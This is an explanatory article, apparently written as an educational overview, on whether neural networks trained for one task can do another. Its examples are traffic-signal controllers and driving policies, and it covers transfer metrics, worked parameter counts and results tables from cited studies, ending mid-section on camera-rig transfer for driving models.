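# Can a neural network trained for one task do another? Traffic control, driving and the limits of transfer

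## What has a trained network learned, and what would count as transfer?

Transfer learning is the part of machine learning that studies whether having learned one task helps a system with a different one. A network trained to run traffic lights cannot drive a car, and many people infer from cases like this that a specialised AI system can never do more than its training covered. Whether that follows depends on what the network learned in training and on what "doing another task" means, since the phrase has at least four meanings.

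### Inside a network

An artificial neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. Take the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak motor sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. Two numbers describe its state: horizontal position and velocity. A network for this problem takes in those two numbers and puts out three, one score each for accelerating forward, doing nothing and accelerating backward, and the car does whichever scores highest. Between input and output lie layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, writes the output of unit $j$ as

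$$o_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i x_i w_{ij}\Big)$$

where the $x_i$ are the incoming numbers, the $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $\sigma$ is the fixed function, often one that lets positive sums through and turns negative sums into zero. With inputs 0.5 and −1 and weights 2 and 0.3, the sum is 0.7 and the unit outputs 0.7. Raise the second weight to 1.5 and the sum falls to −0.5, so the unit outputs 0. Training normally changes nothing except the weights. Whatever the network has learned is in them.

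In supervised learning, a network trains on examples labelled with the right answers, such as pictures marked "cat" or "dog". Its weights start as small random numbers. The training program feeds an example forward through the layers, compares the output with the right answer, and computes a loss, a single number that grows with the error (the average squared difference is a common choice). It then works backward through the layers to find which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. After many repetitions, engineers test the network on examples they held back, typically about a tenth of the data. Because these come from the same source as the training examples, a good result is no evidence about examples from anywhere else.

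Reinforcement learning trains a network without giving it the right answers. The network acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, a number that scores how things are going. In the mountain car task, the reward is −1 for every time step until the car reaches the summit, so the car can only improve its total by getting there sooner. The network computes a policy, the rule that turns what the system observes into what it does. Training shifts the weights towards policies that collect more reward in the long run. This is slow, partly because a single reward may depend on a whole sequence of actions, and partly because the system has to try things out. A common method is to choose a random action in, say, a tenth of cases and the action that looks best in the rest.

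Engineers normally freeze a network's weights once training ends. They do this because nobody supplies correct answers once the network is in service, random trial actions are unsafe on a public road, and a network whose weights keep changing is no longer the one that passed the tests. Plaat describes the forward pass as the network's use and the backward pass as its training, and a network in service runs only the forward pass. It therefore does not gradually learn a second task through exposure to it.

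### When is it a different task?

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), a survey whose measures later work still uses, defines a task by four mathematical objects: the possible states, the available actions, a function giving the state that follows each action, and the reward function. A plainer definition, which also fits supervised learning, is that a task consists of its inputs, its outputs, the situations that come up, and what counts as success. The interface is the form of the inputs and outputs.

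Taylor and Stone list ways in which two mountain-car tasks can differ. The second car may have a stronger motor or a more slippery hill, start from another place, have a different goal, or lack the "do nothing" action. On their strict definition, each of these changes makes a new task. A coarser distinction is more useful for judging what a network can do. If the car merely starts from another place, or the hill is a little more slippery, the task is the same and only the situation is new, because the inputs and outputs keep their meaning and success is still reaching the right-hand summit. When the situations met in use differ from those met in training, engineers call it distribution shift, and a network that fails under it has failed at the task it was trained for. Moving the goal to the left-hand hill makes a new task. The network still takes in the same two numbers and produces the same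 three scores, but a policy with frozen weights will drive competently to the wrong summit. The line between a new situation and a new task is blurry, since enough extra friction will at some point demand a different way of driving, but most of the cases people argue about are clearly on one side of it.

A matching interface proves very little about transfer, as another of Taylor and Stone's examples shows. If the car is turned round, "forward" pushes it left. The policy's inputs and outputs still fit the task, but every push goes the wrong way. Tasks can also look different only because their actions have different names. If the second car's actions are called "right", "neutral" and "left", translating those three names makes the tasks identical.

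### Four routes to a second task

The most literal reading of the claim that a network "does another task" is that it takes the new task's inputs directly, with its weights unchanged. The task it was trained on is the source task, and the new one is the target task. Zero-shot transfer is the network's performance on the target task without any training on that task.

A looser reading lets the network run unchanged behind something new. For the car that someone turned round, swapping the labels "forward" and "backward" is enough. *Prism* (2026) describes a more elaborate case, in which a policy moved from one Go-playing agent to another through a mapping between their internal concepts. It scored 69.5 per cent against GnuGo with no further training. Both agents play the same game, so this is more a change of vocabulary than of task. A written prompt can play a similar role for a large language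 model, which can adapt to instructions while its weights stay frozen. So can an adapter, a small module added to the network, but engineers usually train adapters on the target task, and then the result is no longer zero-shot. Torrey and Shavlik (2009), in *Transfer Learning*, note that in much of the research a human supplies this kind of mapping, so some of the competence came from outside the network.

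Fine-tuning goes further by resuming training on data from the target task, starting from the old weights. How much of the old network is kept varies a great deal. In *A Controlled Study of Double DQN and Dueling DQN Under Cross-Environment Transfer*, Nasir, Dossa and colleagues (2026) went from balancing a pole on a cart to landing a simulated spacecraft. The input layer could not carry over, because the first task has four input numbers and the second has eight, and neither could the output layer. They replaced both with new random weights, kept the two layers in between, and froze those for the first 100 of 500 practice landings before letting everything train. In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition*, He, Romero-Cano and colleagues (2026) kept even less. Their system trains a policy network with the help of "critic" networks, which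 estimate how good each action is. They copied only the first layer of the critics, and the policy started from random weights every time. This still counts as transfer, and in places it helped a lot, though it would be a stretch to call it the same network doing another task.

The last possibility is to train a new network. The code, design and engineers may be the same, but the weights start at random and contain nothing from the source task. Plaat remarks that deep networks work well in many domains, although engineers typically have to retrain them for each. So a very general training method may produce only narrow networks. A company can truthfully say that its AI handles two jobs even if it uses a separate network for each.

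Training one network on both tasks from the start is multi-task learning rather than transfer, according to Torrey and Shavlik, because information flows between the tasks in both directions. In transfer, the target task plays no part while the network learns the source task.

### Measuring transfer

Measuring transfer requires a from-scratch baseline, a network of the same design trained only on the target task. Without this baseline, a success rate of 70 per cent on the target task does not show whether the earlier training helped. Transfer is positive if the earlier training makes the network do better than the baseline, and negative if it makes the network do worse.

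"Better" can refer to the start, the speed or the end. Taylor and Stone call the gain in starting performance the jumpstart, measure speed as the time to reach a chosen threshold, and call the final level asymptotic performance. They add the total reward collected during training, and the ratio

$$r = \frac{\text{area under curve with transfer} - \text{area under curve without}}{\text{area under curve without}}$$

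where the curve plots performance against training time. They insist that no single measure suffices, since a method can win on some and lose on others.

In an invented example, a robot arm has learned to sweep parcels into a chute, and its owner now wants parcels on a shelf level with the belt. When the arm's network is fine-tuned for the new task, sweeping gets many parcels onto the shelf from the start. The awkward ones need lifting, which the network rarely tries because sweeping already earns reward. A second network, trained from scratch, does badly at first but eventually learns to lift. The figures are percentages of parcels shelved.

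| Training steps on the shelf task | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With transfer | 30 | 60 | 70 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| From scratch | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 78 | 85 |

The jumpstart is 25 points, and the transferred network reaches 60 per cent in a third of the time. But it ends 13 points lower and never reaches 80 per cent. Adding up the six columns as a rough area gives 376 for transfer and 288 for training from scratch, so $r$ is about 0.31 in favour of transfer. If both networks stayed at their final levels for seven more columns, the from-scratch network would have the larger total. Transfer is positive in speed and negative in final score, so anyone who reports only one of these is choosing whether transfer looks positive or negative.

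Real experiments come out mixed in much the same way. He and colleagues taught a simulated arm to reach for a point, push an object, slide it, or pick it up and place it, in some versions with a cube in the way. All the tasks share one interface. They read these approximate values off learning curves averaged over three runs:

| Target task | Earlier training | Success threshold | Steps with transfer | Steps from scratch | Final success, transfer / scratch |
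|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, obstacle | Reach | 70% | 100,000 | 500,000–700,000 | 88–90% / 70–75% |
| Slide, obstacle | Reach, then Push | 80% | 400,000–600,000 | 2,200,000–2,600,000 | 85–88% / 80–85% |
| Pick and place | Reach | 90% | 650,000–700,000 | 700,000–750,000 | 100% / 100% |
| Pick and place, obstacle | Reach | 70% | 1,500,000–1,600,000 | 1,300,000 | 76–78% / 80% |
| Reach | Pick and place, or Push | 80% | 4,000–5,000 | 6,000–7,000 | 100% / 100% |

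With the obstacle, pick-and-place was slower and slightly worse after transfer. He and colleagues suggest that experience of reaching in open space steers the arm towards approaches that the cube blocks, though they say their experiments do not isolate this effect. It is uncertain whether transfer did any harm, because their separate success rates for this task are 57 per cent with transfer and 67 per cent without, and the spread between runs is above 20 points in both conditions. Nasir and colleagues report a clearer case, in which they put two network designs through the same pole-to-spacecraft procedure. One did about as well as its from-scratch baseline or better, while the other did far worse than its baseline. Since the tasks were identical, negative transfer must depend on more than the pair of tasks.

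The table also omits the time spent training the source network. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes weak transfer, which treats that time as already spent, from strong transfer, which counts it. Taylor and Stone found that most methods in their survey ignored it. In He and colleagues' set-up, reaching took 20,000 steps of training, and pushing and obstacle-free pick-and-place took a million each. When those steps are counted, transfer still shortens training for sliding past the obstacle, to roughly 1.5 million steps from 2.2 million or more. In the last row, however, a million steps of earlier training save only about two thousand. That makes sense only if the source network already exists for some other reason or is reused for many later tasks. Large pretrained models are the extreme case of such reuse.

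A weak baseline can also make any transfer method look good. *FAST* (2025), which picks the most similar policy from a library for simulated driving and racing, at least compares its method with a tuned from-scratch learner, and claims competitive performance in far fewer steps. *Prism* contains two from-scratch runs with quite different results. In one, the new policy had reached only 27 per cent after 400,000 steps, while the transferred policy had passed 60 per cent by 50,000. The paper bases its claim of an eightfold advantage on this comparison. In the other, under a different training regime, the from-scratch policy reached about 52 per cent after 200,000 steps and eventually about 72, slightly above what the transferred policy scored without further training.

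## Could a traffic-light controller become a driver?

The argument that people draw from the traffic-light case has four steps:

1. Training fits a network's weights to one task.
2. With its weights frozen, the network computes only the function that training fitted.
3. Another task needs another function.
4. So the network cannot do the other task, and it cannot turn itself to that task either, because nothing in it changes the weights.

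The second step is true more or less by definition. The third is shakier. Two tasks need different functions only if they demand different outputs for the same input, and a traffic controller and a driver never share an input, since one receives queue counts and the other camera pictures. In principle, one function could give the right phase for every set of queue counts and the right path for every picture, and a big enough network could compute it. The obstacle is the first step, because nothing in training on queue counts pushes the weights towards good answers about pictures. The argument therefore works for networks trained as traffic controllers are, but it proves much less about networks trained on many tasks at once, such as language models.

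Madeline Schiappa and Ethan Rudd, data scientists at the security company Sophos, argued in Sophos News in September 2017 that warnings of an AI takeover were overblown. They wrote that a network "trained for object recognition cannot also recognize speech, drive a car", or do thousands of other things that people do well. They made an exception for training on several closely related tasks, such as identifying a face and verifying one, but saw no obvious way to go beyond that.

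The psychologist Gary Marcus was more cautious in *Deep Learning* (2018), and claimed only that deep learning "thus far" had limited capacity for transfer. His main evidence came from small changes to a single video game, such as moving the paddle to a different height. Those changes are distribution shift rather than a new task, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a network could do a second job. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued in 2021 that it is a fallacy to place narrow AI on a continuum with general AI. She was concerned with how researchers judge progress, and her point could stand even if engineers could easily retrain a narrow network for a second job.

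Sublime (2024) argues in *The AI Race* that a network cannot connect itself to systems it was not built for, because its input and output layers have a fixed structure. If anyone changes that structure, he writes, training "must basically be done all over again from scratch". He concludes that neural networks are a poor basis for a machine with general intelligence. But "from scratch" is too strong. Sublime himself allows that knowledge from an earlier design could be reused, and Nasir and colleagues did reuse some when they replaced the input and output layers of a pole-balancing network and kept the middle. Changing the interface forces some retraining, and how much depends on how useful the old layers are for the new task.

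### What the two networks do

In traffic engineering, a phase is a set of movements that have a green light together, such as straight-on traffic from north and south. *SocialLight* (2023) describes the most common learned controller as one that picks the next phase from features of the local traffic. The network in *HALight* (2026) also receives measurements from its own junction and picks one phase from a predefined set. The measurements vary between controllers. *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025) uses arrival flow, queue length and average speed for each movement. The basic controller in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Joint Control of Traffic Light Signaling* (Busch, Voelckner and colleagues, 2023) receives the current phase, two facts about how long it has lasted, and four numbers for every incoming lane (density, queue length, total waiting time and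 average speed). With $N_P$ phases and $N_L$ incoming lanes, that makes $N_P + 4N_L + 2$ inputs, or 38 for a junction with four phases and eight incoming lanes.

The reward usually stands for less delay. Busch and colleagues use the negative of the time that vehicles have spent on the incoming lanes. Guo, Cheng and Wang (2022), in *CoTV*, use pressure, a measure of how lopsidedly vehicles pile up around a junction:

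$$r = -\frac{N_{in} - N_{out}}{c}$$

Here $N_{in}$ and $N_{out}$ are the numbers of vehicles on the roads into and out of the junction, and $c$ is the number the longest road can hold. With 12 incoming vehicles, 4 outgoing vehicles and a capacity of 40, the reward is −0.2. If four incoming vehicles get through, the counts become 8 and 8 and the reward rises to 0.

A learned driver for a real car typically takes in the car's speed and pictures from several cameras, and outputs a series of points where the car should be over the next few seconds. Conventional software turns these points into steering and pedal movements. Research simulations often leave out the cameras. In *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026), the network receives the positions, speeds and lanes of all the vehicles as plain numbers and outputs one acceleration. The network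 in *A New Approach to Training Multiple Cooperative Agents for Autonomous Driving* (2022) outputs steering, acceleration and braking. Both networks have two hidden layers (layers between input and output), so their structure is close to that of a small signal controller.

The goals differ even when the same people write both rewards. Guo and colleagues also train vehicles, and reward each one by

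$$r = -\frac{\sum_j (v^* - v_j)}{v^* K} - \sqrt{\frac{\sum_j (a_j/a^*)^2}{K^2}}$$

where the sums run over the $K$ vehicles on its road, $v_j$ and $a_j$ are their speeds and accelerations (with braking counted as zero), $v^*$ is the speed limit and $a^*$ the greatest possible acceleration. Suppose two vehicles share a road with a limit of 15 metres per second. One cruises at 15, and the other does 9 and is accelerating at a fifth of the maximum. The first term is 6/30, or 0.2, the second is 0.1, and the reward is −0.3. A vehicle does well under this formula if traffic on its road flows fast and smoothly, whatever the queues on the cross street, while a signal controller may do best by holding that same vehicle at a red light. Neither formula has a term for collisions, and these vehicles do not steer, so this is driving in a thin sense.

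A driver also has to make decisions more often than a traffic-light controller. Busch and colleagues' controller decides every five seconds. The controller in *HONEST-CAV* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) sets its timings once per signal cycle, which lasts 30 to 150 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres in one second and nearly 70 in five, so its driver has to decide several times a second.

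The consequences of errors also differ. A badly chosen phase makes people wait, and the next choice can repair most of the damage. The network cannot direct vehicles into a collision as long as no phase in the predefined set lets conflicting streams go together and a fixed rule puts an amber light between phases. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Optimization of Traffic Signal Control and Vehicle Routing*, leave the amber to such a rule. In training, they add a penalty for the wait of the first vehicle in each lane, so that a quiet side road eventually gets a green light. A driver's error, however, can do harm that no later decision can repair, such as hitting a cyclist by driving half a metre too far to the right.

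### How much of the network fits

An invented example shows how much of a signal controller could physically be copied into a driving network. The controller has 16 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units each, and 4 outputs, one score per phase. Each unit has one weight for each number it receives, plus a bias, a constant it adds to the weighted sum. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The first hidden layer has 16 × 64 weights and 64 biases, or 1,088 parameters. The second has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160, and the output layer has 64 × 4 + 4 = 260, for a total of 5,508.

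The driver takes in three colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so there are 451,584 inputs. Including the car's speed as another input would add only 64 weights. The driver outputs 20 numbers, which are the two coordinates of each of ten points on a path. If its hidden layers are the same size as the controller's, only the 4,160 parameters between those layers fit.

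Engineers would normally not feed raw pixels into such a layer. They would use an image encoder, a separate network that condenses pictures into a few hundred useful numbers, and ready-made encoders are available. This example assumes one that supplies 512 features. The last column of the table describes a simulated driver with the same seven inputs that Guo and colleagues give their vehicles: the speed and acceleration of the vehicle itself and of the one in front, the distances to that vehicle and to the junction, and the current phase. Its only output is an acceleration.

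| Parameters | Signal controller | Driver, raw pictures | Driver, image encoder | Simulated driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1,088 | 28,901,440 | 32,832 | 512 |
| First to second hidden layer | 4,160 | 4,160 | 4,160 | 4,160 |
| Second hidden layer to output | 260 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 65 |
| Total | 5,508 | 28,906,900 | 38,292 | 4,737 |
| Share that fits from the controller | – | 0.014% | 11% | 88% |

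The total for the driver with an image encoder excludes the encoder's parameters, which usually number in the millions. The same 4,160 parameters make up a tiny fraction of one driver and nearly all of another, although they encode no more information about driving in the second case. Their share depends on how wide the inputs and outputs are, so it doesn't measure how related the tasks are.

Fitting means only that the arithmetic works. For example, unit 1 in the trained controller's first hidden layer might give a high number when the northern queue is long, and unit 2 when the eastern queue is long. A unit in the second layer multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by −2, then adds the results to compute which road needs green more. If a new input layer with random weights takes camera pictures instead, units 1 and 2 each respond to a different arbitrary mixture of pixels. The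 second layer still subtracts one number from the other, but the result no longer compares the queues.

The weights between the layers have no meaning apart from their neighbours. Swapping units 1 and 2 in the first hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the block of 4,160 numbers but not the controller's behaviour. Which of the many equivalent blocks training produces depends partly on the random starting weights. The difficulty arises even between two sets of traffic lights. *Unicorn* (2025) notes that the phase number for straight traffic at one junction may signal a left turn at another.

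### Trying the four routes

Engineers cannot test the 16-input controller on the camera car with its weights frozen and nothing added. The controller expects 16 numbers, and the cameras supply 451,584. Even if someone picked out 16 of those, its output would still be the number of a signal phase. It therefore makes more sense to call its zero-shot driving performance undefined than zero.

Engineers could keep the controller unchanged and build translators around it. Software in front would turn pictures into 16 queue counts, and software behind would turn the four phases into "left", "right", "ahead" and "brake". This can work, but it defeats the purpose. To get "brake" at the right moment, the front translator must feed in queue counts for which the controller picks the fourth phase, so it must already have determined that the car should brake. The controller serves as a four-way switch,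 and all the driving skill is in the translator. The mapping between two Go programs in *Prism* was different, because the policy behind it could already play Go.

With its inputs and outputs translated, the controller could handle one small part of driving, which is deciding who goes first when several driverless cars reach a crossroads without lights. Queue counts describe that situation fairly well, and choosing a phase is a reasonable way to settle it. The network would still be doing its old job, except that the cars would receive its decision by radio, and each car would need a separate system to drive it.

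Fine-tuning would produce a driver, given enough driving data. Engineers would replace the input and output layers, could keep the 4,160 parameters in the middle, and would then train the network. Experiments would have to show whether the old middle layer speeds up training, or makes the result better or worse than a network trained from scratch. How much such layers carry over depends on more than their size. For the camera car, nearly everything useful would come from the image encoder and the new data, so the driver would owe little to the original traffic controller.

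Traffic researchers train a new network rather than adapt an existing one. Guo and colleagues train their lights and their vehicles with the same method, proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that limits how far each update can move the policy. Not every method suits both tasks. Guo and colleagues note that deep Q-learning, a common choice for signals, cannot handle vehicle acceleration, because it scores a list of separate actions and acceleration varies continuously. Transfer would save little time, since training the lights and vehicles together took only 0.65 to 1.58 hours in their simulations.

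### Systems that control lights and cars together

Some systems learn both to control traffic lights and to drive cars, at least in simulated traffic. The clearest case is Guo and colleagues' CoTV. Every second, the system chooses whether each set of lights keeps its phase or moves to the next. It also controls the acceleration of the automated car nearest the junction on each incoming road. The lights receive that car's speed, acceleration and position, and the car receives the current phase.

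They compared CoTV with fixed-time lights and simulated human drivers, and with two earlier learned systems, one for vehicles only and one for lights only. These are the average travel times in seconds, over eight simulated runs:

| Road network | Fixed lights, human drivers | Learned vehicles only | Learned lights only | CoTV, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One junction | 59.8 | 89.3 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
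| Six junctions in a row | 92.8 | 162.5 | 79.9 | 65.2 |
| Six junctions in Dublin | 60.9 | 61.5 | 47.3 | 43.0 |

Controlling only the vehicles made traffic worse, especially on the two artificial road networks, while controlling both the vehicles and the lights worked best on every network. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of what each system controls, because the earlier systems also differ from CoTV in their inputs and rewards. The simulation also assumes that every vehicle has a radio link that never fails or lags.

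CoTV trains two separate sets of weights, one shared by all the traffic lights and the other by all the controlled cars. The lights and cars exchange measurements, but neither network learns to do the other's task.

Busch and colleagues come closer to giving the two jobs a common form. Their second network advises vehicles on speed. Every five seconds it adjusts the advice for the first moving vehicle in each lane by at most a tenth of the speed limit, and the simulator's standard driver model does the driving. This network receives the same inputs as the signal network, plus the current advice. It also has the same four layers of 256 units and learns by the same method. Busch and colleagues still train the two networks separately, with a new pair for every junction, because an earlier benchmark study had found that independent networks did better than more elaborate schemes of cooperation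 and weight sharing.

Adding speed advice to lights that already had detailed vehicle data lowered the average delay in eight of eleven scenarios and raised it in three. The largest fall among the city networks was 20 per cent, in a 21-junction part of Ingolstadt, and the largest rise was 12 per cent, on an artificial grid. Several of the differences are smaller than the spread between training runs, so the result is less certain than eight out of eleven suggests. Busch and colleagues point out that the advice network could have matched the system without advice by leaving speeds alone, so the extra delay in the other three scenarios must come from imperfect learning. A second skill can make the whole system worse even when the networks share no weights, because each network changes the traffic the other has to handle.

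Newer systems divide the work in the same way as older ones. In HONEST-CAV, Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a signal network with 144 inputs and 5 outputs. A separate planner, trained to imitate near-optimal speed profiles, guides the cars, and a forecast of the next green light connects the two. On a simulated network of 16 junctions in Hangzhou, the learned signals cut idling time by 27 per cent compared with a conventional timing method, and by 46 per cent when 60 per cent of the cars used the planner. A reward designed for signal control can be a poor measure of how well signals and cars work together. Adding the planner lowered the signal network's reward even though traffic improved, because smoother driving increased the measured queues and let fewer vehicles through per cycle.

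Peng and colleagues, who combine signal control with route choice, give every agent its own policy network. *Combat Urban Congestion via Collaboration* (2023) gives each set of lights its own network but has platooning vehicles share one. The paper's reason is that lights and vehicles differ in their observations, actions and possibly goals, whereas the platooning vehicles are physically identical.

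None of these systems uses one policy network for both lights and cars, so none tests whether that could work. Designers do share weights across different kinds of road users when those users perceive similar things. *SHRED* (2026) trains simulated vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists with common perception layers, and gives each type its own layers for memory, action and estimating future reward. A cyclist and a motorist both need to know where nearby road users are and how fast they are moving. A traffic-light controller that receives only queue counts has no such perception layers for a car to reuse.

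## Do specialised controllers survive small changes to their own job?

A network trained to control one set of traffic lights should cope far better with another set than with driving a car. The job is the same, and the only change is a distribution shift, such as a junction with a different shape or traffic that follows a different pattern. For a driving network, a comparable change is moving the car's cameras. If a specialised network fails even after a change this small, its failure at a second job needs no special explanation. Researchers have run this easier test on traffic signals, driving and video games, and the results range from collapse to almost no loss in performance.

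### One controller for junctions of every shape

A controller built for one junction often cannot be used at another because the number of inputs and outputs differs. In Busch and colleagues' input format, a T-junction with three phases and six incoming lanes supplies 29 numbers instead of the crossroads' 38, and the controller must output three scores instead of four. Such differences are common in real cities. In a widely used simulation of Ingolstadt, 17 of the 21 junctions have three arms and the rest have four.

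Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Traffic Signal Control through Model-based Reinforcement Learning and Policy Reuse*, avoid part of the problem by giving every junction the same four phases, with separate phases for straight-on traffic and left turns in the north-south and east-west directions. They keep a pool of trained controllers. For a new road network, they select the controllers whose predictions best match its traffic and use them to guide the early training of a new one. They report that this shortens training considerably, but the new controller still has to be trained.

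The controller in *Unicorn* accepts junctions of any layout, because its input describes each one by its traffic movements. A movement is a route from one incoming lane to one outgoing lane. For each movement, the network receives eight numbers, including whether the movement has a green light and how many vehicles are standing or moving on both lanes. It also receives a list of ones and zeros for each phase, showing which movements that phase releases. The network uses this list and the traffic data to score the phase, so "phase 2" can release different movements at different junctions.

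Junctions still differ in how many movements and phases they have. The program fills the unused places with zeros and stops the network from choosing a phase that does not exist. *CROSS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same, with five numbers per movement and room for 36 movements and 8 phases. A T-junction with 12 movements uses 60 of the 180 places for traffic data.

With this format, a single set of weights can control traffic in several cities. The *Unicorn* experiments include a version trained on six road networks at once. On an artificial network of 16 junctions along main roads, its queues averaged 0.97 vehicles, against 0.80 for a version trained on that network alone. On another artificial network and on a simulation of Cologne, joint and single-network training gave average queues within 0.02 vehicles of each other. One controller can evidently handle several layouts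 with little loss of performance, provided it has trained on all of them.

### Unseen cities

Chen and colleagues trained three controllers on three artificial road networks with regular layouts, then ran them with frozen weights on simulations of Jinan (12 junctions) and Hangzhou (16 junctions), using traffic recorded in those cities. They tested their own system, CROSS, alongside Unicorn and GESA, an older design that converts every junction into a standard crossroads.

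The comparison included fixed timings and max-pressure, a simple rule with no weights to train. For each movement, max-pressure takes the number of vehicles waiting and subtracts the number standing on the road beyond. It then gives green to the phase with the largest total difference. If nine vehicles are waiting to go north and two are standing on the road ahead, the difference is seven. If six are waiting to go east and five are standing ahead, the difference is one, so the northbound traffic goes first.

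These are the average delays per trip, in seconds. The first row is one of the networks the learned controllers trained on, and the other rows are new to them.

| Road network | Fixed timings | Max-pressure | GESA | Unicorn | CROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grid, 25 junctions | 404 | 570 | 1,012 | 183 | 152 |
| Jinan, first dataset | 170 | 26 | 77 | 313 | 53 |
| Jinan, second dataset | 91 | 19 | 47 | 218 | 45 |
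| Jinan, third dataset | 139 | 21 | 62 | 254 | 48 |
| Hangzhou, first dataset | 227 | 12 | 58 | 122 | 38 |
| Hangzhou, second dataset | 200 | 21 | 60 | 197 | 56 |

Unicorn did worse in Jinan than lights that ignore traffic, although its inputs and outputs fitted every junction. The averages leave out vehicles that were still on the road when the simulation ended, which makes a jammed network look better than it is. This omission cannot explain Unicorn's poor result, because Unicorn also got the fewest vehicles to their destinations on all three Jinan datasets. Better results in training did not predict better results on new datasets either. Unicorn had far outperformed GESA on two of the three training networks, but GESA had less delay on all five new datasets.

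CROSS did best among the learned controllers. It has six small sub-networks and another component that picks the two that suit each traffic situation. Its delays in the two cities were still two to three times those of max-pressure. Chen and colleagues say max-pressure does well because it reduces pressure directly and does not depend on anything learned from training data.

The comparison puts Unicorn at some disadvantage, because its original joint training covered real cities as well as artificial grids, while here it trained on only three artificial networks. But CROSS trained on the same three and did much better, so the design matters too. Three of the CROSS researchers also worked on Unicorn, so they are less likely to have rerun it carelessly, though they had an obvious interest in showing progress.

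Max-pressure did worse than fixed timings on the artificial grid, where traffic arrives in surges, at anything from 32 to 752 vehicles a minute. No dataset from the two cities goes above 230. The surges may explain the result, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. Max-pressure's results also depend on how researchers set up the simulation. In the *Unicorn* experiments on the same grid, its average delay was 270 seconds, compared with 412 for fixed timings.

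### Letting a rule choose the phase

Zhu and Tan (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control*, build the rule into the controller. They use two versions of max-pressure. One works from queues, which detectors in the road measure, and the other from travel times that connected cars report by radio. A learned network looks at the local traffic and outputs a single number, α, which can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The controller then gives each phase $\phi$ the score

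$$P_\phi = (1-\alpha)\,P^{\text{queue}}_\phi + \alpha\,P^{\text{time}}_\phi$$

and picks the phase with the highest score. It first rescales both kinds of pressure so that they are comparable.

Suppose phase A scores 1.0 on queues and 0.3 on travel times, while phase B scores 0.4 and 1.0. With α at 0.25, A gets 0.825 and B gets 0.55, so A turns green. With α at 0.75, A gets 0.475 and B gets 0.85, so B turns green instead. The network can shift the balance between two sensible choices, but it cannot choose a phase that neither version of the rule supports.

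Zhu and Tan trained the network on a simulation of 45 junctions in the Chinese city of Qinzhou. They then ran it, with frozen weights, on a simulation of 28 junctions in Lianyungang, where the roads and the available phases differ.

| Controller in Lianyungang | Average delay (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Queue rule alone | 191.9 |
| Travel-time rule alone | 172.2 |
| Network trained in Qinzhou | 167.4 |
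| Network trained in Lianyungang | 163.4 |

The imported network's delay was only 2.4 per cent above that of the network trained locally. The main reason is that the network outputs α, a weight on travel times. A weight of 0.75 means the same thing at every junction, whereas "phase 3" can mean something different at each. The rule works out the phase from the local layout, so even a poorly chosen α leads to a reasonable decision. Zhu and Tan also prove that, however badly the network chooses α, queues in their model of traffic cannot grow without limit, provided that demand stays strictly within what the roads can carry.

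The 2.4 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the travel-time rule, which involves no learning, was only 5.3 per cent behind the locally trained network. The network trained in Lianyungang beat that rule by 8.7 seconds and the one from Qinzhou beat it by 4.8, so the transferred network kept a little over half of the benefit of learning. That fraction is rough, since each figure is an average over five simulated runs with a spread of about three seconds.

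Lianyungang was also a fairly easy test, because one of the inputs that mattered most stayed well within the range covered by training. The network's choice of α closely follows the share of connected cars nearby, and it relies more on travel times when that share is higher. The share varied between 20 and 40 per cent during training in Qinzhou and stayed at 30 per cent in Lianyungang.

### A driver with different cameras

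In robotics, an embodiment is the body and sensors that a policy controls. For a car, this includes the rig, which is the set of cameras with their positions and lenses. Changing the rig changes how distance relates to what appears in the image, even though the road and the task stay the same.

On a flat road, the base of an object at distance $d$ appears about $fh/d$ pixels below the horizon in the image from a camera mounted at height $h$, where $f$ depends on the lens. With $f$ at 1,000 pixels and the camera at 1.5 metres, a van 30 metres ahead meets the road 50 pixels below the horizon. If the camera is lowered to 1.2 metres, an object at 50 pixels is only 24 metres away, but a network that has learned to treat 50 pixels as 30 metres will plan as though it had six more metres to stop than it has.

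Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues studied this kind of change in *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs* (2026). A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a general-purpose model of images and text fine-tuned to output movements. Theirs receives images from three front cameras, the car's recent path and, where the data include it, an instruction such as which way to turn. It outputs a path with one point per second. They fine-tuned it first on driving data from Waymo, then on Waymo's data plus a second driving dataset, and finally on both plus questions and answers about street scenes from a third. Each dataset was recorded with a different camera rig.

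They tested the results on 1,000 clips from a dataset by the chip company Nvidia, recorded with a rig that was not used in training. The error is the average distance between the model's planned path and the path the car took in the recording. The model never controls a car in this test, so its early mistakes cannot lead to situations that are not in the recording.

According to Azevedo and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on one rig can fail catastrophically at spatial judgement on another, even if it still recognises what the pictures show. For example, it may identify a van but misjudge its position. They attribute this to fine-tuning, which covers few rigs and uses far fewer examples than the model's original training on images and text. They illustrate the failure with a single clip, so it is unclear how often such severe failures occur.

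Their remedy is an extra task during training. From the same internal features that it uses to plan a path, the model also has to produce a map of the surrounding vehicles as seen from above. A separate, specialised network supplies the correct maps, so nobody has to draw them by hand. The training program minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$$

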